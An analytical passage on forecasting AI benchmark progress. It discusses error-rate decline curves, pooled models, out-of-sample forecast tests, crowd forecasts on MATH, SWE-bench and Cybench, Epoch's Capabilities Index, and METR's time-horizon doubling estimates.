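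Two benchmarks from early 2025 show how differently error can fall over the same period. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic subjects. The ARC-AGI-2 scores below are selected results that ARC Prize verified, for models run without the special harnesses that some contestants built. The exam scores come from its creators or the models' developers, and the models took it without tools such as web search.

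To get a monthly reduction from two results k months apart, take

monthly fall = 1 − (later error / earlier error)^(1/k).

| Month | ARC-AGI-2 error | Monthly fall since previous result | Humanity's Last Exam error | Monthly fall since previous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | – | 91% | – |
| March 2025 | – | – | 81.2% | 5.5% |
| April 2025 | 97.0% | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | 84.1% | 4.6% | 74.6% | 2.1% |
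| November 2025 | 54.9% | 10% | 59.0% | 5.7% |
| December 2025 | 45.8% | 17% | – | – |
| February 2026 | 15.4% | 42% | 51.6% | 4.4% |

From the first result to the last, error fell by 17% a month on ARC-AGI-2 and by 4.3% a month on the exam. Even the slower rate amounts to 41% a year, which is faster than the average rate in the ImageNet competition.

Error on the exam fell by a fraction that varied between 2% and 6% a month, with no clear trend, so a constant fraction is a reasonable summary of so few points. It would be a poor summary of ARC-AGI-2, where every fall in the table was larger than the one before. A logistic curve fits ARC-AGI-2 better. Its speed k, the monthly change in ln(accuracy / error), varied only from about 0.4 to 0.8, while the fractional rate of decline in error varied more than tenfold. On the exam, the logistic speed varied more than the fractional rate, even though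 accuracy also started low.

Sampling noise is too small to explain the acceleration on ARC-AGI-2. With 120 semi-private puzzles, an error rate near 15% has a standard error of about three points, and the last fall was 30 points. An error floor matters more for the exam. If 15% of its questions had listed answers that no correct solver could match, removable error would have fallen by an average of 5.5% a month instead of 4.3%.

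The two series are not independent either, and a study of many benchmarks has to allow for such dependence. xAI's Grok 4 set both July records, and versions of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think set both records in November and February. If Google had released those models three months later, both curves would have gone flat at the same time.

### Pooling the benchmarks

Averaging all the error rates into one curve would not test Liberman's rule. The average changes whenever a benchmark enters or leaves, and benchmarks with high error dominate it. A pooled model instead gives every benchmark its own starting point, rate and floor, while using all of them to estimate what rates are typical. For benchmark i,

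ln(Eᵢ(t) − Fᵢ) = aᵢ − λᵢt + u(t) + noise.

aᵢ sets the starting level, and λᵢ is the fractional rate, equal to −ln r for that benchmark. The term u(t) represents effects shared by all benchmarks in the same calendar year, such as the arrival of a strong new model. It must have no overall slope, because a shared slope could not be separated from the average rate. The λᵢ come from a common distribution, whose average λ and standard deviation ω the model estimates.

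This arrangement makes short series less misleading. Suppose the average rate across many benchmarks is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and three results on a new benchmark suggest a rate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.20. The new estimate gets a weight of

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2.

The pooled estimate is then 0.30 + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 0.36. That is a fall of 30% a year, instead of the 45% estimated from the three results alone. As more results come in, the standard error shrinks and the benchmark's own data get more weight.

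A wrong floor distorts the rate, as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4, so floors should come from checks of the test items wherever possible. Where nobody has checked the items, the model should use a range of plausible floors and include that uncertainty in the rate.

Liberman's rule allows benchmarks to have different rates, so different values of λᵢ are not evidence against it. But each benchmark's rate should stay constant over time. A simple way to test this is to split each series in two and compare the early and late rates. The next table does this for five series, assuming a floor of zero and, for Switchboard, an error of 25% in 2010.

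| Record series | Early fall | Late fall |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, split at 2010 | 3.5% a year | 20% a year |
| ImageNet, split at 2013 | 25% a year | 34% a year |
| House numbers, split at 2013 | 52% a year | 6% a year |
| ARC-AGI-2, split at November 2025 | 8% a month | 35% a month |
| Humanity's Last Exam, split at July 2025 | 3% a month | 5% a month |

Improvement sped up on four of the five benchmarks and slowed on one. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 38% of the time, so this isn't reliable evidence that improvement generally accelerates. The sizes of the changes are harder to reconcile with the rule, because only ImageNet and the exam kept a roughly steady rate. Assuming a floor above zero would make the late falls larger, which would bring the house numbers closer to the rule and move the other four further from it.

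Five famous benchmarks are a poor sample. A proper study would choose benchmarks by a fixed rule, such as including every benchmark published in a given year with a public test and at least 1,000 items. It would also keep the benchmarks that researchers abandoned. Otherwise it would be biased toward successful tasks, as Liberman's own experience is.

Adding more benchmarks helps less than one might expect when the same models set the records. If the results of M benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information about the shared rate as

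M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 60 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is only two. A longer period, covering several generations of methods, would be worth more than another hundred tests of the current models.

How steady a rate must be depends on what it is used for. If a benchmark's λ typically changes by 0.05 between the two halves, a five-year forecast of its removable error will typically be off by a factor of e^(0.05 × 5), or about 1.3, which is good enough for many decisions. If λ typically changes by 0.2, as it did on Switchboard, the factor is 2.7, and the forecast is of little use.

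| Result of the pooled study | What it would mean for the rule |
|---|---|
| Early and late rates differ little more than noise allows, and u(t) stays close to zero | Strong support |
| Rates rise on benchmarks that start near 100% error, then settle | The rule holds only on the upper part of an S-curve |
| Rates rise and fall together in the same years | Progress depends on shared methods, money or computing power, so the rate is not a property of the task |
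| Rates change a lot in both directions, at different times | The rule fails, even if every error rate goes down |

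## Testing forecasts against later results

A curve can fit every past result and still predict badly. An out-of-sample test fits the curve to earlier results only and compares its predictions with later ones. It has five steps:

1. Cut the series at some date. Keep only what a forecaster could have known then, without later corrections to the scores or the floor.
2. Fit each candidate curve to the remaining results.
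3. Predict the results that came after the cut.
4. Score each prediction. Liberman's rule is about fractions, so a suitable measure of the miss is ln(actual error / predicted error). An error rate twice the forecast then counts as much as one half the forecast.
5. Move the cut forward by one result and repeat.

The next table shows this test for the ImageNet competition. The first forecast uses the results for 2010–2013, and each forecast predicts one year ahead. The constant-fraction curve has a floor of zero. The "average fall" method starts from the latest record and applies the average yearly fall since 2010 in the logarithm of the error rate.

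| Year predicted | No change | Straight line | Constant fraction | Logistic | Average fall | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11.7% | 5.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 6.66% |
| 2015 | 6.66% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 3.57% |
| 2016 | 3.57% | −3.1% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 3.0% | −4.9% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.25% |
| Typical miss, as a factor | 1.57 | – | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.26 | – |

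The straight line gave the best forecast for 2014 but impossible ones from 2016 on, so testing forecasts from a single cutoff is not enough. The last three methods did about equally well, so this test doesn't show whether the constant-fraction curve or the logistic is better either. It does show that a curve's fit can overstate how well it forecasts. The constant-fraction curve's forecasts were typically off by 29%, about twice its typical miss when fitted to all eight results.

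Every forecast should at least beat a baseline that assumes no change. This baseline is easy to beat because the record error rate never rises. A harder baseline assumes the typical yearly fall in error rates on other benchmarks over the same period.

### Intervals that widen with distance

Economists have tested forecasts of this kind on much more data. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. For each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the six most recent yearly costs at that date, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

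Farmer and Lafond use the "average fall" method from the table. The logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K, and the forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated μ. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year the forecast starts from the new, lower level. A fitted curve instead treats the good year as a temporary deviation. Farmer and Lafond found that their method was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

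If the forecaster estimates μ and K from m yearly changes, the expected square of the miss, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten years. The typical miss grows with the square root of these values, so it is five times as large at ten years.

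The forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead roughly as the formula implies, but their squares were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by allowing for some persistence, with good years tending to follow good years. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Forecasts were more accurate when they used a longer history, up to 16 changes, the most they tried.

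The method probably looked better than it was because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full period. These included nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

For ImageNet, K is about 0.20 and m is 7. The intervals below use the Student t distribution, as Farmer and Lafond recommend, but leave out the persistence. Including it would make them wider.

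| Years after 2017 | Forecast error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.9–2.6% |
| 5 | 0.37% | 0.09–1.5% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.006–0.65% |

The model was built for costs and doesn't account for two features of error rates. First, a record low error rate can't rise, so the first interval should not extend above 2.25%. Second, and more seriously, error rates may have a floor above zero. The ten-year interval lies entirely below 1%, although a floor of 1% or even 2% is consistent with the ImageNet data. To include that uncertainty, a forecaster can draw many plausible floors, apply the method to the removable error for each, and pool the forecasts.

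### The forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of contest mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. The first results were as follows.

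| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals were accurate and the results independent, at least two of the four results would fall outside them only 5% of the time.

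Whether the famous MATH forecast was too low or too high depended on the date the contest closed. The record of 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, and its developers published the result on the closing day. If the contest had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecast would have been too optimistic.

The long-range forecast was far too pessimistic. In 2021 the crowd expected 52% accuracy on MATH by June 2025, which is an error rate of 48%. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025, so the error rate was already down to 5.2% six months before the forecast date. The Metaculus page also shows a crowd forecast of 95%, but that is from the closing date, when the answer was practically known.

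Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the predictions for June 2023, including his own from July 2022. The MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU record at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing advances would give 74.2%.

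Steinhardt had also listed where he expected the gains on MATH to come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecast. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points from those sources, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) at first gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% in 2024. The record passed that level by mid-2023.

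### A crowd and a curve for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest forecasting survey about five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Also around the start of 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast scores on three of the five benchmarks for January 2026. They extrapolated the best Chatbot Arena rating linearly, then predicted each benchmark score from that rating using a fitted logistic curve.

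| Benchmark | Record at the time of the survey | Crowd | Curve | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The crowd's forecasts had almost the same errors as the curve's on SWE-bench and Cybench, even though the crowd relied on judgment rather than a formula. The RE-Bench forecasts are harder to compare because the curve was based on runs in which the testers had made little effort to improve the harness, and the result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

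The choice of harness affected scores as much as a year of progress did. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness, while the best public harness for the same model reached 62.2%. They therefore forecast 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best harnesses for January 2026. Someone who compared the 54% forecast with the actual record would wrongly conclude that progress had been astonishing.

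The SWE-bench forecast also shows why the scoring rule has to be fixed beforehand. The crowd predicted an error rate of 12%, the no-change baseline was 28.3%, and the actual rate was 19.1%. The crowd was closer in percentage points, since it missed by 7 and the baseline by 9. But the baseline was closer when the miss is measured as a ratio, since it was off by a factor of 1.48 and the crowd by 1.59.

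The FrontierMath forecast successfully predicted the published score, but the 2026 audit found that about 40% of the problems were faulty. The models' accuracy on the sound problems was probably much higher than both the forecast and the published score.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts to forecast the best accuracy on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so well that the institute concluded the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

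The two forecasts imply that error would fall from 86% to 67% in four years, or by about 6% a year. In the records discussed earlier, error fell that slowly only on Switchboard before 2010 and on the house numbers after 2013. So the implied rate was doubtful even before GPT-5.2.

But the score and the forecast may not refer to the same problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that its makers continuously add new contest problems to limit contamination. The best model at launch solved none of the hard problems, but if a later set is easier, the record can pass 14% with less progress than the panel had in mind. A fair test of the forecast requires running the new model on the set that the panel was asked about.

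### Curve, rate, floor or new method

We can find out why a forecast missed by refitting it with one assumption changed at a time. For the two benchmarks from the previous section, we can test the choice of curve by drawing each curve through the first result and the last one before the cut, then using it to predict the February 2026 record.

| Benchmark | Results used | Constant fraction, zero floor | Logistic | Actual error |
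|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | April to December 2025 | 38% | 25% | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January to November 2025 | 51.8% | 44.5% | 51.6% |

The constant-fraction curve was almost exactly right on the exam. It was the wrong curve for ARC-AGI-2, where switching to the logistic curve removes more than half of the forecast's miss in percentage points. The rest of the miss came from assuming the wrong rate, since progress in those two months was faster than the earlier average. Neither curve was better on both benchmarks, and a forecaster would have had to choose between them before seeing these results.

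SWE-bench Verified is the most likely case of a forecast assuming the wrong floor for the error rate. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect system would score 100%, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. A system that failed all of those tasks could score at most 83.6%, so the forecasts of 87% and 88% were above that limit. Epoch AI doubted this explanation, because other analyses had put the share of faulty tasks at 5–10% and various models had together solved 87% of the tasks. The models' combined result is weaker evidence if some of them had memorised solutions. The assumed floor and the assumed rate of improvement may also both have been somewhat wrong.

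MATH in 2022 is the clearest case of a new method, or at least a new combination of methods. Researchers had also tried only a few systems by the time of the forecast, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The Cybench forecast missed partly for reasons unrelated to ability. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, and some gave no sign of having looked at the existing trend.

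### Whether the misses share a direction

The contest's first year and the 2025 survey produced nine median crowd forecasts. Progress was faster than forecast on seven and slower on two. If the forecasts were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time. They weren't independent, because a few language models set most of the records, and that makes an uneven split more likely. Two of the seven underestimates were also tiny.

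Most of the large forecasting misses on language-model benchmarks underestimated progress. These misses matter, but people tend to write about forecasts that were badly wrong, and AI beating expectations makes a better headline than AI meeting them. A fixed list of questions, with every answer counted, is a better sample. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines one such list, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts about AI had found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect more progress than occurred.

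The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, publishes a complete record of its predictions. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Most were about events rather than benchmark scores, and the authors grade themselves, so the record is weak evidence about error rates. If someone kept a similar record for benchmark forecasts, it would settle whether those forecasts are biased.

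### One benchmark or an average of many

An average across benchmarks is easier to predict than a single benchmark because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. By the formula for correlated benchmarks in the previous section, 20 forecasts whose misses have a correlation of 0.2 count as about 4.2 independent ones. If each forecast is typically off by 10 points, their average will typically be off by 4.9 points. Adding more benchmarks would help only a little, since the average's typical miss can't fall below 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 points.

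David Owen's 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Forecasts are especially hard while a benchmark is on the flat lower part of its S-curve, because low scores there could reflect either a slow start or a very difficult test.

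*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) investigates a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer among the listed options depends on how likely it is to write the wrong options, as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the correct answer's probability, among everything it could write, from 10% to 30%, but raises one wrong option's from 5% to 35%. The larger model now gets the question wrong where the smaller one got it right, even though the correct answer's probability among everything it could write has improved smoothly.

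An average across benchmarks is less useful to someone who needs to know about one task, such as finding security flaws, and its meaning can change as benchmarks are added or removed. On their single capability scale, Ho and colleagues extrapolate from about 2.65 for GPT-5 to 4.4 in October 2028. Refitting the scale with new data can shift or stretch it, so anyone checking that forecast should keep the original models and benchmarks as fixed points.

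### Dates or compute

Pimpale and colleagues compared the two inputs in out-of-sample tests on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical forecast error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
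|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined score on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release dates predicted later results better than compute did in two of the three comparisons. Compute was the better predictor for models in general, since a weak small model can come out on the same day as a strong large one. Among record-setting models, the date also reflects better methods, which compute leaves out. The test even favored compute, because the analysts knew how much the later models had used, while a real forecaster would have to predict it. But there were few record-setting models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the ranking could easily change.

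Researchers who forecast manufacturing costs face a similar choice between using time and using cumulative production as the input. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two kinds of forecast usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, though those based on production were slightly more accurate. Similar errors are expected as long as both inputs grow steadily.

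Stating the expected compute in a forecast matters when compute grows at a different rate than expected. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold a year for three years, but it grows only threefold a year. The final compute is then smaller than expected by a factor of (5/3)³, or about 4.6. With an exponent of 0.3, the removable error would be 58% higher than forecast. A forecaster who stated the expected compute can later substitute the actual figure and check whether the power law was wrong or only the compute estimate.

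### Forecasts for 2026

Some forecasts for 2026 can already be checked. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best system to reach the expert level of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, but the best score passed 1 in 2025. That was still inside their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years reflects the uncertainty, but hardly any result could have contradicted the forecast. They also expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark, and a score of 90% would have been as likely to come from memorised solutions as from better programming.

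Scoring end-of-year forecasts before December overcounts those that underestimated progress, because they can be proved wrong at any time, while forecasts that were too bold can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews ten qualitative predictions from January with five months of the year left. One of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, turned out to be hard to judge. A separate numerical forecast from January, about the length of software tasks that AI can complete, already looked too cautious in March.

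### What to state in advance

A failed forecast is evidence against a trend only if the forecaster ruled out the usual excuses in advance. The following is a complete forecast for an imaginary benchmark with five recorded yearly changes.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Version 2, all 2,000 private items, scored by the benchmark's owner |
| Harness | The owner's standard one, a single attempt, no internet access, at most $5,000 per run |
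| Deadline | Scores published by 1 January 2029 |
| Data used | Records published by 1 January 2027, when the lowest error was 20% |
| Curve | Constant fraction, with a floor of 3% from an audit of 300 random items |
| Rate | ln(removable error) falls by 0.30 a year, with K = 0.20 |
| Forecast | 12.3% error, with an 80% interval from 8.6% to 18.6% |
| Score | Size of ln(actual error / predicted error), compared with no change |
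| If the test changes | Rerun the new record holder on version 2, or declare the forecast void |

Forecasters need to specify the harness in this much detail because people will argue about it later. After GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH using a tool that runs code, forecasters disagreed about whether the score counted, because human contestants are not allowed calculators.

The deadline matters too. For one year ahead, the same method gives an 80% interval from 12.0% to 20.6%. This includes the current record of 20%, so the forecast would pass even if progress stopped completely. At two years, a record still at 20% would fall outside the interval and count against the trend.

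One miss is weak evidence against the trend, because a fifth of results should fall outside an 80% interval even if the trend is real. With five forecasts on benchmarks whose records come from different systems, three or more would miss by chance about 6% of the time. The forecaster should publish all five together, along with the number of misses that would make them give up the trend.

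## Following progress across successive benchmarks

A forecast for one benchmark stops being useful once the best systems score close to 100%, because the test can't measure any further improvement. Scores on the replacement test usually start near zero. In February 2026 the record on ARC-AGI-2 reached 85%, and a month later the best score on the new ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%. A chart joining the two series would show a false drop in AI ability in March. Most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so measuring a longer trend requires putting many tests on one scale.

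Ho and colleagues do this with the logistic model from the section on the yearly rate, where S is a system's ability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S − D)))

A system whose ability equals a test's difficulty gets half the items right. Suppose the best system's ability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. Three tests have difficulties of 110, 130 and 150, and all have a slope of 0.2.

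| Year | Best ability | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 110 | 50% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 120 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 130 | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 140 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 150 | 100% | 98.2% | 50% |

Ability grows at the same speed throughout, but scores on each test rise slowly at first, then rapidly, and then plateau. Someone who watched only test A would think progress had nearly stopped in year 3, when scores on test B were rising fastest.

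A test with a steeper slope is better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, the coding test WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and the ARC-AGI puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% accuracy on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. If the best models' ability rises by 14 points a year, the first gain takes two and a half years and the second takes eleven months.

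### Linking old and new systems

Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so both have to be estimated from scores, which works only if some models have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model scored 20% on test B and never took test C, while a new model scored 80% on B and 5% on C. On B, the new model's odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 and the old model's are 1 to 4, so they differ by a factor of 16. If C has the same slope as B, the same factor applies there. The new model's odds on C are 1 to 19, so the old model's should be 1 to 304, or a score of about 0.3%.

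With real data the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires many models that have taken several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks, because nearly all scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

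The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the WinoGrande test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 the index covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch leaves out models released before 2023, takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings, and adjusts scores for guessing and known faulty items. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit gives a range of plausible values for each model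 and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force scores to rise over time.

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two connected straight lines to the record scores and estimating the break point, where the lines meet, from the data. On their scale, the record rose by 0.35 units a year before the break in April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so these rates are roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year.

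The ratio of the two rates was 1.95, just below the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for declaring an acceleration. Even a ratio above 2 would have been weak evidence on its own, because when they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI has since described the April 2024 break as a 90% acceleration, and found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

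Better evidence comes from an April 2026 comparison in which Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted data not used to fit them. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The choice of curve mattered more than how the data were prepared, which did not change the broad conclusion. Several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

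On the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML alone, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of work. Mathematics and programming are easy to train on because answers can be checked automatically. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other fields, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

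The old rate is less certain than the new one. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, a rise of only 3 points a year. Ho and colleagues found a faster rise of 8 points a year before the break, probably because their series starts earlier and includes the leap to GPT-4. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the rate between these two models could be anywhere from zero to 7 points a year.

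Since September 2024, the record has risen at a nearly constant rate: 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. The line Epoch AI fitted through all the records rises 14 points a year. More recently, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about that model, lists 173 as the best score of any model, 18 points above GPT-5.2's own score. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and at 14 points a year the record would take until March 2027 to rise that far, so it is somewhat ahead of the line.

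That 173 is not directly comparable with the scores in the September table, because refitting also changes old scores. For example, GPT-5.2 had 153.3 points in September and has 155 on its own page, although the model has not changed.

### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the scale

A single number can rank models only on the mix of skills its benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their ability scores on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Adding ten more coding tests would raise Claude's score relative to Gemini's even if neither model changed. Because the method uses one overall score per benchmark, splitting a test in two would double its weight.

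Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch chooses benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible, but developers also focus most on widely used tests. If they train specifically for those tests, the index will overestimate what their models can do elsewhere. Epoch's own test runs and the outside leaderboards help against selective reporting, but they can't correct for such training.

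In 2026, analysts posted an independent rebuild of the index on an online forum, with human baselines added. They entered nine levels of human test-taker, from an average person to a committee of experts, as if they were models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can fit both. To fit one anyway, the analysts dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy. Whether a model ranked above or below people therefore depended partly on which benchmarks they kept.

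They then fitted four abilities per test-taker instead of one.

| Ability | Top models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human level |
| Long practical tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown |

The last row is unknown because nobody has run the current top models on the tests that define this ability. Most of those tests were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier, which already scored around 90%. People rank higher on that ability, but only against a fixed set of old models. A benchmark can be used to compare generations of systems only while someone keeps running it, and few people want to pay to run a saturated test.

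The estimates of the four abilities are also less certain than they look in the table. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits gave different answers without extra assumptions. The analysts had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, the human levels came out differently in four of the ten runs, with the top models still below the average person on puzzles.

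### METR's time horizon

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster than the human would.

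METR pays experienced professionals to do the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the probability is 67% on a one-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% at half an hour, which is the model's 80% horizon.

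This is the same logistic model as before, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The same progress can therefore look very different on charts of the ECI and the time horizon. If ability on a logarithmic scale rises in a straight line, the horizon in hours grows exponentially. Whether AI capability grows linearly or exponentially thus depends on the unit. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, a rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months. The two measures are not fully independent, because METR's results are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

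In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the resulting doubling times depend heavily on when the series starts.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | About 7 months | 3.3× |
| Since 2019, new tasks | 196 days | 3.6× |
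| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17× |

The shortest period has the fewest models, so 89 days is the least certain of these figures. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised some recent values. The correction lowered those values by up to 20% but hardly affects the trend. If only the last value in a two-year series falls by 20%, an 89-day doubling time becomes about 93 days.

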